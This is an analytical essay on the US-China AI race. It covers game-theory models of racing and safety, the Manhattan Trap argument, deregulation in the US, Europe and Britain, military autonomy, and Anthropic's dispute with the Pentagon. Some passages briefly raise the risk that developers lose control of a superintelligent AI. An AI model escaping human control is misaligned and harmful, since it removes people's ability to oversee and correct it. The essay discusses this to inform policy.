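These are risks of disaster inside the model, not estimates of the real risk from AI. The pattern matters more than the numbers, and it includes a surprising result: the race is usually more dangerous when teams know more. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its margin over the runner-up, divided by enmity. At full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 takes a 70% risk of disaster. The pattern has exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, sharing information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and they seldom win.

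The model supports Anthropic's claim that a large lead makes the leader more careful. It also applies to companies. Several American labs compete closely with each other, so a domestic rule that binds all of them could make them safer even if China did nothing. In the model, though, teams can't decide against building AI, and a team that is behind can't win by gambling.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops both restrictions. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and in each period they can use the most powerful version they know how to build, use a weaker version they understand better, or wait. Both states would rather lose the race than have a disaster occur.

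Safer technology can make the race more dangerous, because states become more willing to use it. In one example with low enmity, both states always use the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, both wait while one is ahead. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the total chance of disaster. But past a certain point, further advances always reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this point comes sooner when enmity is high, because fierce rivals would have taken the risk anyway.

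They also find that a clear lead isn't always safer than a close race. A state that is far behind tends to give up, and one that doesn't much mind losing tends to wait. But a capable state with a bitter rival just ahead may decide that cutting corners on safety is its only chance of winning. In that case the risk falls if the trailing state catches up. This is a serious problem for the idea that the United States can make everyone more careful by extending its lead, especially if the lead is large enough to frighten Beijing but too small to make it give up.

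Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments have advisers, armies and far more to lose than participants in an experiment, but the result fits the model of Stafford and colleagues better than the idea that laggards become more cautious.

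*The IAEA Solution* considers a deal in which a laggard gives up work on a particular technology and the leader shares other technical knowledge in return. Such a deal can be self-enforcing, since either side would lose by ending it, but when the prize is large it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

Researchers disagree about whether each side should know how the other is doing. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study races for a dangerous military technology under different levels of information. They find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small advantage greatly improves the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues assume an extreme case, in which the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that revealing capabilities can raise or lower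 the risk, because states compete less if they discover they are far apart but have more reason to compete if they discover they are close. Published estimates that China is only months behind could therefore increase the pressure to race, whether or not they are accurate.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how two states' decisions to race depend on the gap between them and the cost of losing control of superintelligent AI. Both pause if they think that cost is high enough, and both race if they think it is low and they are nearly level. Between these cases, both may be willing to pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. A pause is more likely when the prize for winning is smaller or when it is uncertain whether anyone can build such a system. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*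 (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative risks to a model could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing removes it, which makes pausing look better than it probably is. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. Still, both their model and the RAND model, which has no link to the institute, favour restraint when the shared harm from racing is large enough.

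### The Manhattan Trap and its critics

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the main reasons for racing: superintelligent AI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and want to survive. They argue these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose everything has reason to attack the leader's data centres or steal its model. An AI that could overpower any army would also be disastrous if its developers lost control of it. A jump in capability large enough to give a decisive military advantage would leave them little time to learn how to control it.

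Their last argument is that an American victory might destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. Whoever controlled such a system inside the United States could overpower the country's other institutions, and a race would force the government to build it quickly, in secret and without public input.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer that neither build superintelligence, which makes the contest a stag hunt, or what they call a "trust dilemma". In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2, and holding back alone 0. (Their table matches this description only if the second country's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%, which is why they think imperfect verification would be enough.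 But the 10 is only illustrative, and the threshold depends on it. If mutual restraint were worth 2.5, a country would need to be about 67% sure.

Abraham and colleagues cite *The Manhattan Trap* without setting out to rebut it, but their model shows why its conclusion is not guaranteed. In the model, the contest becomes a stag hunt only if both governments think the danger outweighs the gain from being first. A president who thinks the danger is exaggerated is still in a prisoner's dilemma, even if *The Manhattan Trap* is right about the danger. Leaders' beliefs may therefore have to change before they can reach any agreement.

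Hunter Ash, quoted in the forum post, objects instead that a country can keep nuclear weapons in reserve to deter attacks, but if a rival secretly builds superintelligent AI that works as intended, it is too late for the country to start building its own. His objection is a good reason to demand much more than 11% confidence. It doesn't show that a country would want to cheat on a rival it trusted, because cheating still carries the risk of losing control.

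The argument also applies to only part of today's race. A government may want faster AI progress for its economy or armed forces without expecting a decisive advantage, in which case the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe are smaller. They concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to recognise, but work on useful products could gradually become such a project, with no obvious point at which a treaty should apply.

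### What changes when one racer is a democracy?

Armstrong, Stafford, Abraham, Roussel and their colleagues leave out the form of government. Political scientists have studied how it affects the credibility of threats and promises, mostly in military crises. Their findings matter here because each side in a stag hunt cooperates only if it trusts the other to do the same.

Open debate should make a democracy's plans easier to read. Kenneth Schultz argued in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) that foreign leaders have more reason to believe a government's threat when an opposition party supports it, and he found that other states resisted democracies' threats less often. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged this kind of evidence in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), showing that standard datasets contained few real threats. With better data, they found no democratic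 advantage. Nobody has tested the idea on AI. Chinese officials can follow a debate in Congress, but they won't learn from it what American companies have built and not released.

Voters may also punish a leader who breaks a public promise, which would make the promise more believable. James Fearon set out this theory of "audience costs" in 1994. Michael Tomz tested it in survey experiments in 2007 and found that Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who never made it. But in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Jack Levy and colleagues found that people punished a president less for entering a conflict after promising to stay out than for backing down from a threat. A promise to slow AI is also a promise of restraint, which suggests that voters might forgive a president who broke an AI agreement to keep up with China. Katzke and Futerman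 also regard public statements as weak commitments, and doubt that any realistic promise could bind a state that thinks its survival is at stake.

Autocrats can face punishment too. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that senior officials in many one-party states can remove a leader who fails. She found that these states' threats were about as credible as those of democracies, but that threats from regimes in which one person controls the elite were less credible. Xi Jinping has concentrated power in his own hands, so it is unclear which group China now belongs to.

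Elections can help hold a government to its promises, but they can also bring in a successor who reverses them. Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, three years after the Obama administration negotiated it, and he later revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Evidence from military alliances is mixed. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that democracies were less likely to violate their alliance commitments, while Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid in war. An AI agreement that Congress wrote into law would be harder to reverse than one that depended on the president.

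Secrecy makes an autocracy's restraint hard to believe. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge programme to develop them until the Soviet state collapsed. One case can't show how often autocracies cheat, and democracies keep military secrets too, but an independent press, an opposition party or a court is more likely to expose cheating in a democracy. An autocracy could reassure its rivals by letting inspectors in, but it would risk revealing other military secrets. In the stag hunt at the start of this section, a country holds back only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will too. Secrecy that lowered its confidence from 60% to 40% would therefore be enough to start a race that neither country wanted.

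## Are states racing, and how has the race argument changed law in democracies?

Signs that the American and Chinese governments are racing would include policy changes made in response to each other, safeguards dropped to save time, and leaders who name winning as the goal. Judging by these signs, the US government is racing, though more consistently in what it says than in what it does. China's government also competes hard, but it is less clear that it is competing to build the most capable models.

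### Matching moves and dropped safeguards

Chips are the best example of one government reacting to the other. The first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from the Taiwanese factories that made its chips, and kept the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. The Biden administration then restricted sales of AI chips in 2022 and 2023. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, describes these measures as shocks that made an old Chinese ambition urgent. Nvidia held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41%. Some of this shift was automatic, because Chinese companies could no longer buy the chips they wanted. But the Chinese government is also responding deliberately to American policy. Its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary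 measures" to overcome the controls.

In spending, though, American companies are doing much more than keeping up with Chinese ones. When Chan testified in April 2026, four American companies planned to spend a total of $650 billion that year, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Alibaba has less capital and can't buy as many advanced chips, so it might well spend more if it could.

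The US government hasn't always acted as if it were racing. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted the sales. A government that thought every month of its lead mattered would probably not have approved the sales, unless it expected them to keep China dependent on American technology.

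When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, he ended a requirement that developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. The revocation looks like a safeguard dropped for speed, but it was not a response to a particular Chinese move. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day, and Trump had promised the change during his campaign.

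China's regulators softened their 2023 draft rules on generative AI, but they have added more rules since. Chan notes that American government testers found the safeguards on Chinese models easier to bypass. That may be a sign of haste, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies removed earlier protections.

### What the leaders want

Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" when reporters asked whether AI needed stricter rules or a slower pace. According to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026), he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". He also accepted that the authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology. He did not explain what winning would mean, so it is unclear from his answer when the race would end.

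Chinese officials reject this language in public. After Amodei called for pacing and tighter limits on chip sales to China, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Chen Yixin, a senior security official, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries' innovation, and warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political security.

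These replies are weak evidence that Beijing isn't racing, since a country that is behind has good reason to call for cooperation and object to chip controls. But they do show that Chinese officials see the American lead as a threat. Commentators can make the replies sound more official than they are. For example, Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, although it came from a newspaper editorial.

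China's actions tell us more. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", partly because of what they lack and partly because of government policy. Chan's testimony gives the details. He says Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI. They want to use AI throughout the economy, and Chinese companies compete mainly in three ways:

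- **Cost.** Chinese labs design models that use only part of their network for each piece of text, and store the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on fewer chips. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites data from the measurement firm Larridin in which Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at a fifth of the cost of American ones.
- **Open models.** Anyone can download and adapt most leading Chinese models. They made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, a larger share than American models.
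- **Machines.** The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a priority for a new $138 billion state venture fund.

The Wire China likewise reports that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority. This undermines the most frightening accounts of the race, which assume that Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence first. But it is hard to tell how much of this is the leaders' choice. Chinese labs work on efficiency largely because they are short of chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI. With more chips, these labs might compete harder at the frontier.

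A country that competes on the cost and use of AI is still racing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories adopt AI, and that the factories then produce data that improves it. Chan himself, in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, writes of a "contest between nations over global power and influence". There is therefore more than one race, and the United States could slow down at the frontier without giving up the others.

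### Companies or states?

Much of the so-called race between the United States and China is a race between American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers, investors and researchers if China had no AI industry. The lead on Epoch's index changes too often for a Chinese rival to explain the pressure on American labs.

The distinction matters because a government can control its own companies by law but needs an agreement, or some form of pressure, to affect another state. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, seems to think that slowing down needs neither. Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ* reports that in September he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He is right that no law stops a single company from slowing down, but companies that agree to do so together may break competition law. Amodei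 and other executives have therefore asked the government for an exemption.

### How companies have used China in lobbying

Some researchers think talk of a race has helped create it. The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper by its author, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, which traces how technology companies used the race argument in Washington. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a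 full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

Others used the same fear to argue for different policies. The investor Marc Andreessen cited the threat of Chinese dominance in an essay against safety regulation, while Amodei used the prospect of China building powerful AI first to argue for export controls. Even if both men are right about the danger, a legislature needs other reasons to choose one policy over another.

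The article provides good evidence that companies used the race argument, but less evidence that it changed policy. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, an increase that might have happened without lobbying. Transformer's critics could also point out that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, previously supported two research groups that helped shape American policy on China, and has close links with Anthropic, as the article discloses.

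Talk of a race could still help to create one. In a stag hunt, a government that believes its rival is racing should race too, even if that belief is wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that the idea of competition has made cooperation with China unthinkable to many people in the American AI industry and government. It also attributes weak regulation to technology leaders backing Trump in return for a free hand. If so, the administration might have opposed AI rules even without a Chinese rival.

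### The missile gap

American officials have overestimated a rival's programme before. In August 1958, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think the Soviet Union had about four in service.

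The agencies had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, which turned out to be far more than the Soviet government had decided to build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting about mass production. The fear benefited the US Air Force, missile manufacturers and Kennedy. His administration soon learned that the United States was ahead, but continued a build-up that eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own force, partly to catch up.

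An error that large is less likely for AI models, because American researchers can download and test most Chinese ones. Estimates of what Beijing intends to build are much less reliable, as estimates of Soviet plans were in 1958.

The missile gap also shows that a threat can be real even when companies profit from it. The Soviet Union had few missiles, but they carried nuclear warheads, and it later built many more. Chinese models are close behind American ones, and China's military wants to use them. A company's financial interest is a good reason to check its numbers, but it doesn't make them false.

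### Overriding state laws

Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." But the first big attempt to use the China argument against state AI laws failed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

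Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win it. He also made three specific objections to state laws: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, some laws force companies to build "ideological bias" into models, and some regulate business beyond the state's borders. These objections would apply even if China had no AI, but the race explains why Trump thought the matter too urgent to leave to Congress.

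A president can't repeal a state law, so the order uses lawsuits and funding to pressure states. It created a Justice Department team solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it directed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

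This pressure may have worked in two states. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, a Republican bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a sitting senator from his own party with 69.5% of the vote. Connecticut, however, passed a broad AI law over industry opposition.

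Industry groups that want a single federal law now argue more from cost than from competition with China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates, based on its own assumptions, that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the group's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a debate in December that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses. The main House bill has moved towards overriding only the weaker state laws.

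### Executive Order 14409

China had a more direct effect on the federal government's plan to examine new models. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026, but called it off hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). There may have been other reasons. Some sources told Nextgov/FCW that several chief executives could not attend (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). Sacks and other industry figures had also reportedly called the president (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

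Trump signed a weaker version of the order on 2 June. An earlier outline had asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 90 days before public release, and the final order reduced this to 30, according to Defense One (2026). The scheme is voluntary. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not name China, although China was the main reason Trump gave reporters for the delay. In the order, he credits America's lead to its refusal to stifle companies with "overly burdensome regulation".

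Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or approval, so Congress could still create one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes the order as "stopping short" of licensing. Defense One's report that the order forbids agencies to require licences for new models is broader than the order's wording.

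The China argument is weak here because 60 more days of access would at most have delayed the release of finished models, without slowing research.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union has postponed some of the AI Act's main duties. Under an "omnibus" law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators can evidently move quickly to postpone duties when a deadline is near. The omnibus law took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the AI Act.

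The European Commission's main reasons for the delay were practical, because technical standards were late and many governments had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. But the Commission also wanted to make Europe more competitive, and Mario Draghi's influential 2024 report had compared the EU unfavourably with the United States and China. More than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and the Trump administration had pressed for lighter rules. China was at most a background reason. The delay will do little to help Europe catch up in frontier models, because the omnibus left in place most of the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models.

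In Britain, the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to impose binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. A dispute over copyright and a wish for a broader bill delayed it further. By September 2026 the government still had no such bill on its list of AI plans, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was calling for one. The pressure came from an ally, and fear of China was not the main reason for the delay.

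### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and, Semafor reported, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The revision did not change any law, but it weakened one of the voluntary promises the public relies on while there is no law.

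Competition was the central reason. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The first version of the policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. The exception now covers any competitor, including ordinary business rivals such as OpenAI and Google. Because leads among AI companies are so short, the promise may seldom constrain Anthropic.

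### Is deregulation mutual?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief behind many of these changes the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that a country gives up safety rules to win the race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI creates real security problems. But he argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three claims are true, and he rejects all of them: that speed brings a lasting lead, that fewer rules bring more speed, and that a faster country is safer even without those rules.

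Abiri argues that an American lead would not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. These figures overstate his case, because such percentages mean little and China is still months behind. But he is right that any particular advance gives American companies only a short advantage, so a permanent loss of safeguards is a lot to accept in return.

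On speed, he claims that good rules often help innovation, relying heavily on research into environmental regulation. One review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This supports the view that regulation can do little harm to competitiveness, but not that it usually makes companies faster. China's approval system for chatbots delayed products without stopping the industry, which also fits the more modest claim.

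His third argument is most convincing for rules that deal directly with dangerous capabilities. If a government stops requiring developers to test whether a model can help make biological weapons, an enemy may benefit as much as the country's own companies do. The argument is weaker for other rules, such as Europe's delayed duties on hiring software, which protect job applicants but do little to keep weapons from a rival.

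The evidence least supports the word "mutually" in Abiri's title. China kept adding rules in 2025 and 2026 rather than dropping them in response to American deregulation. The pressure to deregulate has spread more clearly between democracies, from the United States to Britain and, to a lesser extent, the European Union. An agreement with China would not by itself remove that pressure, because British and European governments would still worry about losing investment to the United States.

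## Does military competition leave time for democratic control?

Premise 4, that acting sooner gives a lasting advantage, is most plausible in war, because a legislature can't reverse a defeat the way it can amend a bad law on chatbots. Armies also keep their best software secret. American researchers can test a Chinese chatbot but not the software in a Chinese missile, so planners on both sides have reason to assume the worst about the other's weapons.

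Combat also leaves little time for decisions. US Central Command claimed that AI helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in early 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many crews attacked at once and planners had probably chosen many of the targets beforehand.

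The danger of delay depends partly on whether nuclear deterrence holds. A democracy that can retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to conquer, even if its drones are a year behind. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei doubts that this protection would last, because powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that this may not be possible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume it isn't.

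### Fast weapons and fast purchases

How fast a weapon reacts is separate from how fast a state buys it, though people who argue for haste often confuse the two. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without waiting for a sailor's order. The gun has to react within seconds, but the Navy had years to decide when sailors may switch it on. A legislature can likewise decide in advance where autonomous weapons may operate and what they may attack.

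Jamming creates pressure for autonomy, because a drone that loses contact with its operator must choose its own target or give up the attack. In June 2026 a report claimed that ten Ukrainian drones had lost their link and then found and attacked Russian soldiers by themselves. The developer's account is hard to check, but a government can write rules for such cases before a battle.

Democracies buy weapons slowly, but not mainly because they deliberate about them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology. It also notes that in 2025, for the first time, the military spent a whole fiscal year on a stopgap budget. Congress could speed up purchases by passing budgets on time, without giving up any scrutiny of the weapons.

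### The American rules

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition can be hard to apply. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Human operators had directed it towards the station, but AI apparently picked out the propane tanks there, according to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* Whether the drone was autonomous under the directive depends on whether its target was the station, which the operators chose, or the tanks, which AI apparently chose.

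The directive does not ban such weapons but requires that their design let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. A defence secretary can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

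The current secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants the military to move faster on AI. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" force, and in September Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). In June, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

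That same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed rules in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. Autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or shut them down, and would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The draft would forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing nuclear targets. The senators proposed these limits but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

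Two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced the bill that supplied most of these rules. The committee finished its draft two days later, and the Republican majority accepted the text. Congress can move this fast partly because it passes a defence policy bill every year, while civilian AI has no equivalent annual bill. But the committee's draft was not yet law, and in mid-November the defence policy bill and the defence budget were both still unfinished. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicted that the two would "get resolved at the same time".

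### What outsiders know about China

Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities, but there is little public evidence of what the army has achieved. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is one of the best counts of the army's AI purchases, though it is old. It found 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 public procurement records from 2020 and estimated that the army spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Public records leave out secret contracts, and a contract doesn't show whether a system works.

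China's diplomats have called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but in a 2018 paper for UN talks they defined these narrowly. One of the five defining features was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would rule out little.

China's army answers to the Communist Party, whose leaders insist on "absolute leadership" over it, and political commissars share authority with commanders. This insistence on control could make Beijing cautious about autonomous weapons, because a weapon that chooses its own targets might start a fight the leadership did not want. It could also make such weapons attractive, since software would let leaders depend less on officers they distrust. Their distrust showed in October 2025, when the Party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission that commands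 the armed forces. Nobody outside China can say which motive is stronger, so the claim that China will hand decisions to machines faster because it has no independent parliament is a guess.

### What AI does to democratic control

Congress controls the military mainly through money. This works best for things legislators can count, such as ships. A data centre is harder to judge, because the same chips can run payroll software or select targets. Legislators still control the money, though. The Trump administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It wanted Congress to approve both through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House Appropriations Committee called this approach "risky and uncoordinated",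 and its Senate counterpart moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's requests back into the ordinary budget.

Democratic control of military AI requires honest reports. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on six projects had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and on three they did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is too small to show how common such problems are across more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But GAO was able to question officials and publish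 the results for voters to read.

AI could even improve reporting, because software can record why it chose a target in more detail than a soldier is likely to remember, but someone has to demand the records. Democrats take over the defence committees in January 2027, with Reed in line to chair the Senate's, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

Weapons tests are less reliable when a system keeps learning after deployment, because it may behave differently in battle than it did in testing, and an enemy can deliberately feed it misleading data. Ordinary software updates cause a milder version of this problem. A Pentagon rule from September 2026 requires a person to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But the administration has proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's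 main office for operational testing by two-thirds. Even older automation needed more testing than it got. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen.

The last safeguard is that soldiers can refuse. Amodei worries about having too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Suppose that an unlawful order needs n people to carry it out, and that each refuses with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that everyone obeys is:

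(1 − r)^n

| People needed | Each has a 1% chance of refusing | Each has a 5% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

These numbers are invented, and the formula exaggerates the protection that comes from needing many soldiers, because soldiers watch what their comrades do and commanders can replace those who refuse. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court jailed him, and other soldiers carried out the massacre. Still, a ruler who needs thousands of soldiers has to worry about refusals in a way that a ruler with a drone army would not.

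### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the refusal came from a company, Anthropic, rather than a soldier. Neither side disputes the main events, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not directly see how the military used the model or block a forbidden use.

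In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January Hegseth made a similar clause compulsory for all AI contracts, in a memo with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on killing without human supervision. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill unsupervised, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI would do for surveillance when they wrote the existing laws.

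On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei replied publicly that the military makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, accusing the company of trying to dictate how the military fights.

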